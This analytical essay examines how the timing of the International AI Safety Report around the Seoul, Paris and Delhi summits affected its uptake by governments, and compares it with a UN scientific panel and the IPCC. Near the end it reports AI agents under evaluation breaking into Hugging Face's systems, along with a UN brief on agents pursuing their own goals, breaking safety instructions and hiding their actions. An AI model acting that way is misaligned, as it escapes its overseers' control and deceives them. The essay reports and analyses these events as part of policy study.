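| Ghana News Agency | Science paper | Call for leaders to "get serious" | Yes |
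| WSLS | Full report | New risks | Yes |
| Idaho Business Review | Full report | New risks | No |
| Euronews | Full report | Job losses and biological attacks | No |
| Computer Weekly | Full report | Its publication | No |
| Jackson | Full report | Rapid progress | No |
| Free Malaysia Today | Full report and Bengio's talk | Loss of control | No |
| Lowey | Full report | AI agents | No |
| Clarke | Interview with Bengio | Arms race and superintelligence | No |

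Only one of the nine headlines about the report mentions the summit, compared with two of the three about the Science paper. That makes sense, since the Science paper addressed the leaders about to meet, while the report made no requests of anyone. The sample is small and not random, and several of the stories come from the same two or three news agencies.

Inside the stories, the summit was more prominent the second time. Landi and Hemmadi left the Seoul meeting until near the end. AP mentioned Paris in its second paragraph, and Euronews and Computer Weekly put the summit in their subheadings. The British government may have contributed to this, because it put the Paris summit in the headline of its January release but had left Seoul out of its May headline.

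### Competing news

Each launch coincided with a bigger story about AI. On 17 May 2024 the news came out that OpenAI was dissolving the team responsible for the safety of its future models, days after the team's leaders had left. Hemmadi ended his article with this. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had also announced new products in the days before the Seoul summit.

The January 2025 launch competed for attention with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had released its R1 model on 20 January. By the day of the launch, the model had unsettled financial markets. That day, The Spectator Australia's *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher* (2025) described the model as having shaken the world. Two days later, OpenAI released its own new reasoning model, o3-mini.

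DeepSeek probably drew press coverage away from the report, but it also gave journalists a reason to write about it. AP cited the rivalry between the United States and China to explain why their shared backing of the report was notable. The following week, Bengio used DeepSeek as his main example of a race that was bad for safety. If Britain had published the report in December 2024, as it first intended, the report would not have competed with DeepSeek for coverage, but journalists would also have lacked this reason to write about it.

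### What the summits added to the attention

There was no launch of the same text without a summit to compare with, so the coverage can't show how much of the attention was due to the date. The launch-day stories are especially hard to interpret. AP called the report the first of its kind and pointed to rare cooperation between Washington and Beijing, and both points would have been newsworthy in any month.

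The summits seem to have given each report a second chance at coverage, and the later stories are better evidence of this. Clarke, Free Malaysia Today and Jackson all published theirs between 5 and 7 February 2025, seven to nine days after the launch, when a report is usually no longer news. Clarke told readers that the report was about to be presented at the Paris summit. In May 2024, the interim report returned to the news on the day the Seoul summit opened.

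In three of these four stories, though, the main subject was a warning from Bengio or his Science co-authors, and the report appeared as background or as his credential. A summit also attracts other people with something to publish. The Science authors' publicists, like the British government, had timed their announcements for Seoul, and they got the larger headlines.

Press coverage is a poor measure of whether officials read the report. Neither the British government nor Mila gave download or readership figures in its launch material, and no public figures are known. Citations are hard to count because the report's name changed. AP still used the old title on launch day, as did Bengio and his co-authors in their February paper, so a search for the new name alone would miss both.

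Daily visitor numbers for the report's web page would be more useful. The translated summaries came out only after the Paris summit, so new material could not have caused any second rise in visits on 10 and 11 February 2025, and the summit would be the most likely cause.

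## What governments did with the report in Seoul and Paris

The summits' programmes and statements are better evidence of how governments used the report than newspaper stories. In Seoul, the organisers put the interim report on the ministers' agenda, and the ministers acknowledged it in writing. In Paris, the hosts left the full report out of their published programme, and the governments that signed the final statement did not mention it.

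### The ministers' meeting in Seoul

Leaders met online on 21 May 2024 to report on the promises they had made at Bletchley. Technology ministers met in Seoul the next day, with Donelan and Lee as co-chairs. *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), the UK government's programme, includes the interim report only in the first of the ministers' two sessions. Participants would use it to discuss emerging risks from frontier models and ways of reducing them, and would plan the final version. The second session covered energy, jobs, disinformation and bias, although the interim report discusses these too.

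Bengio wrote that the team delivered the interim report at the summit on 22 May. There is no known public record of what he told the ministers. His blog post is the best guide to what he wanted people to remember. In it, he listed risks and described the uncertainty about the pace of progress and the limits of every known safety technique.

The programme lists the intended audience as representatives of the EU, the UN and the 30 countries taking part in the report, along with people from companies, universities and civil society. These governments had nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, who had already seen a near-final draft, so a well-organised ministry would have learned little new. According to CSIS, the hosts invited China to this meeting but not to the leaders' session.

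### What the ministers wrote

Ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the EU then issued the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). China was not one of the 27. They discuss the report in one paragraph near the end, where they "note the publication" of the interim version, resolve to work together on future evidence-based reports, and look forward to the final version before the French summit.

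The ministers "commend" Britain and South Korea for their work as co-chairs, but in the next paragraph they only "note" the report, a word that in diplomatic texts acknowledges a document without approving of it. The rest of that paragraph is more valuable to the report, since the ministers back further reports as well as the one already under way and make the French summit the deadline. Five days earlier, the British government had said it expected the final version by the end of 2024.

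The ministers also recognise two ways frontier AI could pose severe risks. A model could meaningfully help terrorists or other non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons. It could also evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They ask for more data on the risks from highly capable agents.

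The ministers' wording suggests that they drew on a source other than the interim report, although the report also covers biological weapons and loss of control. They write about "frontier AI" throughout, even when describing the report, and never use its term, "general-purpose AI". They name chemical weapons, which the report leaves out, and don't mention the cyberattacks it covers. They also omit the report's caveats about the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control.

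Both worries also predated the report. Wildeford (an AI forecaster) points out in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) that governments had already warned at Bletchley of deliberate misuse and of problems in controlling AI. The ministers in Seoul may simply have been developing their own earlier text.

The report could still have influenced the ministers' statement. Officials normally agree on most of such a statement before ministers arrive, which leaves little room for a report published five days earlier. But the panel had seen the draft report before it was published, and a nominee could have passed it to colleagues who were negotiating the statement. Successive drafts of the statement could show whether anyone changed a passage on risk after reading the report. The ministers acknowledged the report, but no documentation so far establishes that it influenced their account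 of the risks.

### The promise on thresholds

The most specific commitment in Seoul was about thresholds, the points at which a model becomes severely dangerous unless its developer adds safeguards. A model might cross one, for example, if it could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. The ministers planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify these thresholds and define the capabilities that would cross them. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France.

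The wording is cautious, since governments can hardly break an ambition to develop proposals for consideration. But they now had a task and a deadline, and the task required the kind of evidence Bengio's team was collecting. The team could not propose thresholds, since that would have been a policy recommendation, but it could tell governments what models were able to do.

The ministers are not known to have made a joint proposal afterwards. The final statement in Paris did not mention thresholds and only noted the "voluntary commitments" launched at earlier summits. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* says the hosts ignored the Seoul promises entirely.

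Companies did better with their own promise in Seoul, which was to publish risk-management frameworks in time for Paris. Many of the sixteen companies that made the promise kept it, according to CSIS, but the French company Mistral published nothing. Wildeford praised new frameworks from Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, but thought most frameworks lacked detail and needed much clearer thresholds. The ministers had said they would help with that work.

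None of the companies presented its framework at the summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who wrote about the summit for RUSI, recalled presentations that participants had hurriedly organised in hotels around Paris. Although the host did not give the companies a hearing, the summit date had worked as a deadline for most of them, as it had for Bengio's writers.

### Where Bengio presented the report in Paris

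The UK government records that the full report was "presented at the AI Action Summit in Paris" but does not name a session. Other accounts put Bengio at events around the summit:

- On Thursday 6 February, he presented the report at the École normale supérieure, as the Kenyan newspaper The Standard reported. This was the first day of the "AI Action Week" that France had organised before the summit.
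- Shortly before the summit opened, he discussed it on a panel with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.
- On 11 February, while the leaders were meeting, he presented it at a conference on testing AI. The organiser was the French think tank Renaissance Numérique (2025), with Microsoft, the law firm August Debouzy and the association Impact AI as partners.

Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Transformer used the same phrase and called the occasion a side event. Neither gives a day or a room, so they could mean one of the events above or another one inside the Grand Palais, the summit's main venue. Both were dismayed by the summit, which may have affected their wording. But CSIS, in a calmer account, also describes Bengio as "omnipresent" at the side events.

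The hosts' own plans suggest the same. The French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* never names the report. It announced talks and round tables "focused largely on solutions" for 10 February, and a meeting of heads of state and government for the 11th. This is only an outline, and the programme could have included a short presentation of the report, but if so, the hosts did not advertise it there. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, had expected more. Its guide to the summit, *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), listed the completed report among the deliverables.

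The panel with Fu Ying is the best-documented discussion of the report in Paris. According to the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu thanked Bengio for a "very, very long" document, added that the Chinese translation ran to about 400 pages, and admitted she had not finished it. The two then argued about open-source AI. Fu thought openness helped people find and fix problems, and Bengio replied that it also helped criminals. The full report has a section on open-source AI, so the panel did discuss part of its subject matter. But Fu was by then an academic at Tsinghua University and was not negotiating for China.

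### The Paris statement

At the end of the AI Action Summit (2025), the participating governments issued a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. It does not mention the report, its findings on weapons and cyberattacks, or loss of control. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for their work on safety and promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. The only scientific assessment they named was the UN's independent panel on AI, which had not yet been set up.

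Bengio's blog post on the interim report lists risks that can be compared with the two statements.

| Risk on Bengio's list | Named by ministers in Seoul? | Named in the Paris statement? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Yes, as a severe risk | No |
| Loss of control | Yes, as a severe risk | No |
| Cyberattacks | No | No |
| Scams and deepfakes | No | No |
| Disinformation | No | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
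| Effects on jobs | Yes | Yes |
| AI divide | Yes | Yes |
| Market concentration | No | Yes |
| Environment | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy | Yes | No |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes, as intellectual property |

The ministers in Seoul named seven of the twelve subjects, and the governments in Paris named six. This overlap does not prove that the report influenced either statement. The French hosts could have reached these subjects through their own working groups, which began meeting in summer 2024 and drew more than 700 people. The group on jobs was already planning the network of observatories that appears in the final Paris statement. The main difference between the two statements is that the Paris one does not mention the most extreme risks.

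The wording was also settled before most delegates arrived. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft that EU officials circulated to member governments on 7 February, is nearly identical to the final text. Negotiators later replaced one sentence about mapping the governance of AI, but nothing Bengio said in Paris during the summit changed the paragraph on safety, which stayed the same.

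### Who refused to sign

The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris statement, but China signed it. The published list has 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, while CSIS counted 61 signatories. Wildeford noticed that Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye were also missing, although they had signed the Bletchley declaration. All four had also joined the ministers' statement in Seoul.

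A spokesperson said that Britain did not sign the declaration because it offered too little "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal with harder questions about national security, although the government agreed with much of it. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation in a July letter to another member of the House of Lords, and added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity. However, in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said it was difficult to pinpoint what the government disagreed with.

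The complaint about national security fits the full report's findings on cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither the spokesperson nor Twycross cited those findings, so the match does not show that ministers held out for a stronger text because of them.

The American government declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, a magazine for English solicitors. The closest it came to an explanation was Vance's speech, in which he warned the summit against an "overly precautionary regulatory regime". This suggests that Washington would have liked the statement even less if it had included more about severe risks. CSIS reported American unease about the text's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusion and the environment.

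Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a report in The Times that the Americans had demanded a statement that did not mention existential risk, the environment or the United Nations. The final text mentions the environment and the UN but not existential risk. American pressure may explain that omission, but the French government also had its own reasons for shifting the focus away from existential risk.

### Why France changed the subject

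In July 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that the French government had already given the risks of frontier AI a lower priority in order to promote its own vision of AI governance. Bengio's team was still more than four months from finishing the full report.

The hosts gave several reasons in the press kit. The first was that, by their count, only seven countries belonged to all the main international initiatives on AI and 119 belonged to none. They also objected to the concentration of the technology in a few private companies and considered its energy use unsustainable. A summit confined to the dangers of the most advanced models would have offered little to countries that had no such models. Pouget and colleagues had made a similar criticism of the interim report.

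France also had its own interests. Tech Policy Press describes the wider agenda as part of a strategy to make France more independent of the great powers and more credible with its European partners. On the evening of 10 February, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment (*Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, 2025). He promised faster permits for data centres and simpler rules, and promoted France's nuclear electricity to investors with the slogan "plug, baby, plug". He did not discuss the dangers of advanced AI that evening, and left regulation for the leaders' meeting the next day. There, according to DW, he again called for less red tape but added that AI needed rules for people to trust it.

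The Paris hosts did acknowledge that AI has risks. In the press kit they promised work on cybersecurity and on "serious risks" from malicious use, and they scheduled an exercise in which 250 to 300 AI and security specialists would rehearse a crisis. They also referred to the report indirectly, writing that Bletchley had started an effort to establish a solid scientific consensus on AI and that the time had come to develop technical solutions and common standards. On this view, others had taken care of the science, and Paris could move on to the next stage.

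A summary of the summit published by the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, defends this approach. It calls the report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred "tools not rules". That contrast is a little unfair, because Bengio's team had reviewed many tools and proposed no rules. The French account of the science has a similar weakness, because there was no consensus to build on for the largest questions.

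Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for AI, opened the summit by saying it was "high time that we move from science fiction" to real applications, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer both took this as a dismissal of existential risk. Bouverot could have cited the report's experts on current systems, but they disagreed about future ones, and the phrase "science fiction" implies that this disagreement was settled.

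### The critics, including the chair

As the summit ended, Bengio wrote on X that science showed major risks on a timescale that required leaders to take them much more seriously, and that the summit had "missed this opportunity", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Bengio again went further than the report, whose experts did not agree on a timescale.

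Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called the summit a "missed opportunity" in a statement to Euronews (2025), but his concerns were partly different. He wanted the next summit to focus on keeping democracies ahead in the AI race, the coming economic upheaval, and risk. Bengio had spent the previous week warning against that race. Stuart Russell, a senior adviser to the report, had already read the draft statement when Transformer leaked it, and called its omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude".

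Other participants saw more value in the week. Rebecca Finlay, who runs the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit groups, told Axios that the right people were in Paris and were having the right conversations, even if the official outcomes showed little progress. CSIS described civil society and researchers as holding a lively and entirely separate summit. This is a fair defence of the side events, but Bengio's report was meant to inform governments, and critics complained that the leaders were elsewhere.

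### Similar timing, different results

Bengio's team published in time for both summits, and delegates to Paris had more days to read a longer and better text. Yet the full report did clearly worse than the interim one, both on the agenda and in the final statement. Good timing was therefore not enough to secure influence, and Paris is strong evidence that a summit does not oblige governments to respond to a report, or even to acknowledge it.

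Seoul is weaker evidence for the opposite view than it first appears, because Britain had commissioned the report, employed most of its secretariat and co-chaired the ministers' meeting. British officials could put the report on the agenda and ask other countries to note it. Britain was a guest in Paris. The simplest explanation for the difference is that the report had a sponsor among the hosts in Seoul but not in Paris, though the change of administration in Washington probably also made the Paris text harder to strengthen. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that many people in AI safety had underestimated how fast political priorities were changing.

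The hosts, France and India, had chosen other priorities, and an earlier final version of the report would probably not have changed that. The interim report had been public since May 2024, before the working groups started meeting, and both governments had members on the advisory panel, so they knew what sort of evidence was coming. Publishing so close to the summit was still a weakness, because the full report appeared months after the working groups had begun and only nine days before EU officials circulated the nearly final statement.

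### Uses after the summits

The report's influence is better judged by what officials do after a summit than by the summit statement. Even if leaders ignore the report at the summit, officials may use it months or a year later in a law, a code of practice, regulatory guidance or a spending decision, as UN bodies did with the Stern Review on climate change.

Soon after the Paris summit, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025) that they thought the summit had sidelined the report's scientists, but they saw progress elsewhere. Early drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contained promising rules on managing risk, and Britain was still investing in its AI Security Institute. Both developments fit the report's findings, but Campos and Touzet did not attribute either to the report, and the British institute predates it.

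The clearest documented link is to the United Nations. The Paris statement left out Bengio's report but reaffirmed governments' commitment to a UN scientific panel on AI. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, were the panel's co-chairs when it released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, to which several other members of Mila had contributed. That governments turned to Bengio again shows confidence in him and in the idea of a scientific review, but it is not evidence that a particular finding changed a policy.

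Some officials have also kept discussing the work with him. In February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute, joined a panel on the second report at the summit in India, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Their participation is evidence of interest in the report, but showing that a government used it would require a law, code or budget whose drafters cite one of its findings as a reason for what they did.

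## Whether a different publication schedule works better

Since the Paris summit, Bengio has led several publications that followed other schedules. They can be compared with the summit reports only roughly, because they also differ in length, subject and authorship.

### Updates with no summit

In the foreword to the first Key Update, Bengio wrote that AI was changing too quickly for one report a year to keep up. His team published that update on 15 October 2025 and another on 25 November, according to a release from the International AI Safety Report (2025). Both came out before the next summit, in February 2026. The October update is about a tenth as long as the second report and covers new AI capabilities and what they meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight of AI. The November update covers risk management and technical safeguards.

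The October update added a good deal to the full report. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions written by experts, models from early 2024 had scored under 5%, and the best now scored about 26%. Several companies had also released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. One example in the update is Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released in May, so officials who relied on these reports for such news waited almost five months.

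The team published nothing newer for 259 days after the full report, then published two updates within six weeks, the second only 70 days before the next edition. While the full report was the latest edition, its evidence was on average 240 days old. If the October update's evidence was about 60 days old when it came out, which roughly fits its test results from July and August, the update lowered that average to about 164 days on the subjects it covered. Publishing it halfway between the two editions would have lowered the average only to 150 days.

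The lateness was probably a staffing problem. In spring 2025 the team was still planning and had few people to write an update. The October update had the same lead writers as the second report, and nearly everyone in its writing group went on to work on that report. Updates seem to be easy to produce when the writers are already drafting a larger report, and much harder at other times.

The review was also lighter. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback, but the acknowledgements list only a few individual researchers and no companies or civil society groups. *First key update* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, lists four Australian organisations as contributors, so the acknowledgements may be incomplete.

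There is little sign that the October update drew attention from outside the project. One of the few articles about it was by Bengio and its two lead writers. The Australian page is better evidence of outside interest. The department republished the text under its release date and revised the page in June 2026, so at least one government took up an update without a summit. However, Australian officials already had a route to the text through Liming Zhu, the country's member on the advisory panel. The limited attention fits the view that summits bring readers, but a short technical supplement would probably get less coverage than a full report whenever it was published.

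### The second report and the Delhi summit

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) returned to timing publication around a summit, releasing the second report on 3 February 2026, 16 days before the India AI Impact Summit's sessions of 19 and 20 February in Delhi. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the writers considered evidence published before December. The team had about ten months from the start of planning to the evidence cut-off, compared with less than seven between the interim report and the first full report's cut-off, although it spent some of the ten months on the Key Updates.

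Much of the extra effort went into review. Outside specialists read early drafts of the sections, and then the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society read a combined draft. The team thanks about 70 individuals, 30 civil society organisations (up from 19 for the full report) and 18 companies (up from 14), including OpenAI, which was not among the full report's reviewers. The text is shorter, with its conclusion on page 146 instead of page 214, at least partly because the team had narrowed the scope.

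The longer schedule did not make the evidence fresher. At least 64 days passed between the newest evidence and publication, compared with 55 for the full report. The evidence was 80 days old when the Delhi sessions opened, compared with 67 at the start of the Paris summit. A more experienced team still needed about two months, a period that included Christmas. This makes it somewhat more likely that review and production, rather than a wait for Paris, took up most of the full report's 55 days, but officials could have held both texts for a summit.

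The Indian government welcomed the report, at least in writing. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, wrote in a foreword that the summit would "showcase" the report. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data in another foreword. He also wrote that the report covered the concentration of power, although it has no section on that subject. A French minister had also co-signed a foreword before the Paris summit, but the French hosts then left the report out of their published programme, so a host's foreword is weak evidence that a summit will use the report.

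The best evidence from Delhi is still the panel discussion with Singapore's minister and the director of Britain's AI Security Institute. No known record shows the leaders discussing the findings. But the summit may have prolonged press interest in the report. China Daily ran a story about it on 14 February, eleven days after the launch, and other outlets had similarly returned to the full report just before the Paris summit.

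The summit calendar did not keep the United States involved. The advisory panel had members from 30 countries in October 2025, but the chair's web page for *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists only 29, and the United States is the one missing. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version. The American government is not known to have given a reason. It had left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement the month before, so it may have objected to international commitments in general rather than to the text.

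### A UN meeting that has to hear the report

The UN's scientific panel has a stronger position than Bengio's report, which no AI summit was required to consider. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) calls for one summary report a year, with thematic briefs when the panel thinks they are needed. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the panel presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new forum for all member states, and can brief the General Assembly up to twice a year.

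In its first year, this arrangement created a deadline much like Seoul's. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, and on 3 March they elected Bengio and Ressa as co-chairs. The panel published its report on 1 July, 120 days after that election and five days before the first Dialogue opened in Geneva on 6 July. The equivalent gaps for the interim report had been 106 days and four days. Ressa told reporters at the launch that the members had written the text in "about a month and a half", according to the United Nations transcript.

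The UN had described the July milestone as the panel's "inaugural annual report". But Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that a comprehensive report had clearly been impossible in the time, so the panel would deliver a "preliminary" one (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). In both 2024 and 2026, governments chose the meeting date first, and Bengio's colleagues kept to it by publishing a smaller report and promising a fuller one.

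The preliminary report was at least up to date, citing a source dated 28 May, only 34 days before publication (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). That was still not recent enough for one reporter at the launch, who asked about the American government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models, which the government had reversed the night before.

The panel gave up most outside review to work so fast. Its seven working groups could read each other's drafts, and a small editorial group with at least one volunteer from each working group met weekly. But Bengio told the Assembly that a process for consulting outside experts was still only a possibility. UN officials do not review or approve the findings.

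The members also had to agree with each other. Ressa warned the Assembly that 40 scientists who need a consensus "build toward the center", and described the result as the minimum of their concern. Bengio's own report has less of this problem because its chair can settle a dispute and publish. A large panel with a short deadline may produce a more cautious text than a smaller team would, because there is less time to win over the doubters.

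At the Geneva meeting, the panel got what the rules had promised. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that all 193 member states were invited to the Dialogue, that the panel's report informed it, and that the panel presented the report in plenary. American officials took part at working level. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* says delegates discussed the findings in four thematic clusters. Governments in Paris gave the full International AI Safety Report much less time. But the Dialogue cannot regulate anything, so governments could listen to the panel without acting.

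The panel also cited the second report and adopted its term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting too early and waiting too long for proof. This use did not depend on a summit, but it came from scientists rather than ministers, and two of those scientists had been senior advisers to the report.

### A brief about an incident

The UN panel's next publication was a response to a security breach. In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 21 September, 82 days after the preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on the breach.

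In July the panel had listed planned subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Loss of control was not on the list, but the panel left room for other urgent subjects. That flexibility is an advantage over an annual report. The second report was by then the latest edition of Bengio's review, and its evidence was more than nine months old. It had concluded that AI systems still lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk.

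The two texts conflict less than they seem to, because they define loss of control differently. The second report defines it as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. The UN panel defines it more broadly, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. People stopped the agents in this incident, so it does not meet the second report's definition. But the UN panel found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had occurred together in a real system. An official who read only the February text would not have learned this.

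The panel first drew the modest lesson that someone had overlooked basic cybersecurity. It worried more that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control or take the uncertainty as a sign that AI would stay controllable. The brief is therefore fairly careful about its one case, although the press release also says that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling".

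The panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for texts that its editors have not finished with, while world leaders were gathering in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week. The panel's terms of reference did not require it to publish a brief. Its members could choose their own date, but they still chose a diplomatic one and published an unfinished text rather than miss it. The press release also seems rushed, since it prints one sentence of a panel member's quotation twice.

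This is good evidence that the panel expected leaders to pay more attention that week. It is weaker evidence that the diplomatic calendar determined the schedule, because the panel would have wanted to publish quickly after a summer incident anyway. The meeting may have changed the publication date by only a week or two. "Unedited" refers to the language and layout, and does not show that the panel skipped scientific checks.

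It is also unclear whether the date brought many more readers. IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026) came out the same day, but a breach involving two well-known AI companies would have been news in any week. Its summary also described the episode as a Hugging Face security test, although OpenAI was running the evaluation.

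### The IPCC's slower cycle

The IPCC publishes its main climate assessments roughly every five to seven years. In between, it produces special reports on narrower subjects. The best known is the report on 1.5°C of warming. Governments asked for it at the Paris climate conference in December 2015, and the IPCC published it in October 2018, two months before that year's conference in Katowice, Poland.

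Even the slower institution therefore works to diplomatic deadlines, but it knows them years ahead. The cutoff for research was 15 May 2018, so the newest evidence was 146 days old at publication. Governments then still had to comment on the final draft and approve the summary.

Some governments resisted the IPCC report even though governments had asked for it. In Katowice, only two months after governments had approved its summary, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the findings and wanted only to "note" the report. Ministers in Seoul used the same verb for the interim AI safety report. At the launch of the UN panel's preliminary report, Bengio cited the political wrangling over IPCC summaries as a reason to keep scientific findings separate from negotiations.

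A cycle of several years would be too slow for AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. At that rate, that length would double between 12 and 21 times in seven years. Climate science also advances during an IPCC cycle, but a new assessment mostly refines the previous one.

### The schedules side by side

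| Publication | Time to prepare | Age of newest evidence at publication | Review outside the writing team | Audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | 106 days from the naming of the panel | At most 9 days, because of one late edit | Advisory panel and five British organisations | Ministers' session in Seoul |
| Full report | 202 days from the interim report to the cut-off date | 55 days for the chapters | Advisory panel and 33 organisations | No known place in the main Paris programme |
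| First Key Update | Unknown | About two months | Advisory panel and a few individuals | None assured |
| Second report | About ten months, including planning | At least 64 days | Advisory panel, 48 organisations and about 70 individuals | A promised showcase in Delhi |
| UN preliminary report | 120 days from the election of the co-chairs | 34 days | No formal process | Global Dialogue, under UN rules |
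| UN brief | Less than a summer | Weeks | Unknown | None assured, but leaders were in New York |
| IPCC report on 1.5°C | Almost three years from the request | 146 days | Two rounds, then approval by governments | Governments that had asked for it |

Publications with more outside review tended to have older evidence, but some of that delay is worth accepting. A quick brief can describe an incident, but the second report needed specialists in biology, economics and computer security to check one another's chapters, which no team could do well in a few weeks.

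The time between editions matters more than the delay before publication. Suppose that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. It would grow by between a quarter and a half in the 64 days between the second report's cut-off and its publication, and threefold to eightfold in the year until the next edition. Faster printing or a shorter review would therefore do little to keep the report current, while a mid-year update would do much more. This is only one measure of progress, and conclusions about jobs or safeguards may go out of date more slowly.

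Whether a report is guaranteed an audience depends more on the institution behind it than on its publication date. The full report and the UN preliminary report each came out shortly before an international meeting. The UN panel had a right to present its report to governments, whereas Bengio's team in Paris depended on the hosts for the chance to do so. The UN arrangement is only a year old, and its delegates have yet to show that they will act on what they hear.

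So far, a mixed schedule looks better than any single one. A thoroughly reviewed annual report could be the foundation, with shorter updates at fixed points in the year and briefs when something important happens. Bengio's team came close to this in 2025, but published both updates late in the year. A mixed schedule would cost more because the writing team would have to stay on between editions, and a mistaken brief could damage trust in the main report. The Key Updates and the UN brief are too few to show how serious that risk is.

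### A third edition and a permanent home

There is no known public announcement of a third edition of the International AI Safety Report or its date. The last two editions had cut-off dates at about the start of December and were published roughly two months later. On the same schedule, a third edition would be close to its cut-off date now, in early December 2026. The lack of an announcement could mean a later date or a different format, or only that nobody has announced it yet.

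The UN panel has a clearer timetable. Its next annual report will inform the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That gives the panel about ten months after the preliminary report, the same time Bengio's team had for the second report. The members also now know each other and have a text to build on, so the 2027 edition will be a fairer test of the UN schedule than the first.

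The International AI Safety Report has no known permanent host, and Britain still hosts its secretariat under a temporary arrangement. For the second report, nine of the fourteen secretariat staff came from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, and the Crown owned the text.

The report could move to the UN panel, which has a standing mandate, a secretariat and a regular audience, and which Bengio already co-chairs. However, the panel's 40 members would then have to agree on the report, and a UN body's funding is not necessarily secure. In June, Bengio asked member states to keep funding the panel's in-person meetings, which he considered vital.

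Keeping two reports would be closer to what Pouget and colleagues proposed in 2024, although they expected the UN's to be slower. In 2026 the UN panel was quicker, and it chose loss of control, a central subject of Bengio's report, for its first brief. If the two bodies continue to overlap, governments will have to decide whether a second opinion is worth the cost of another secretariat. Bengio's role in both makes that opinion less independent.
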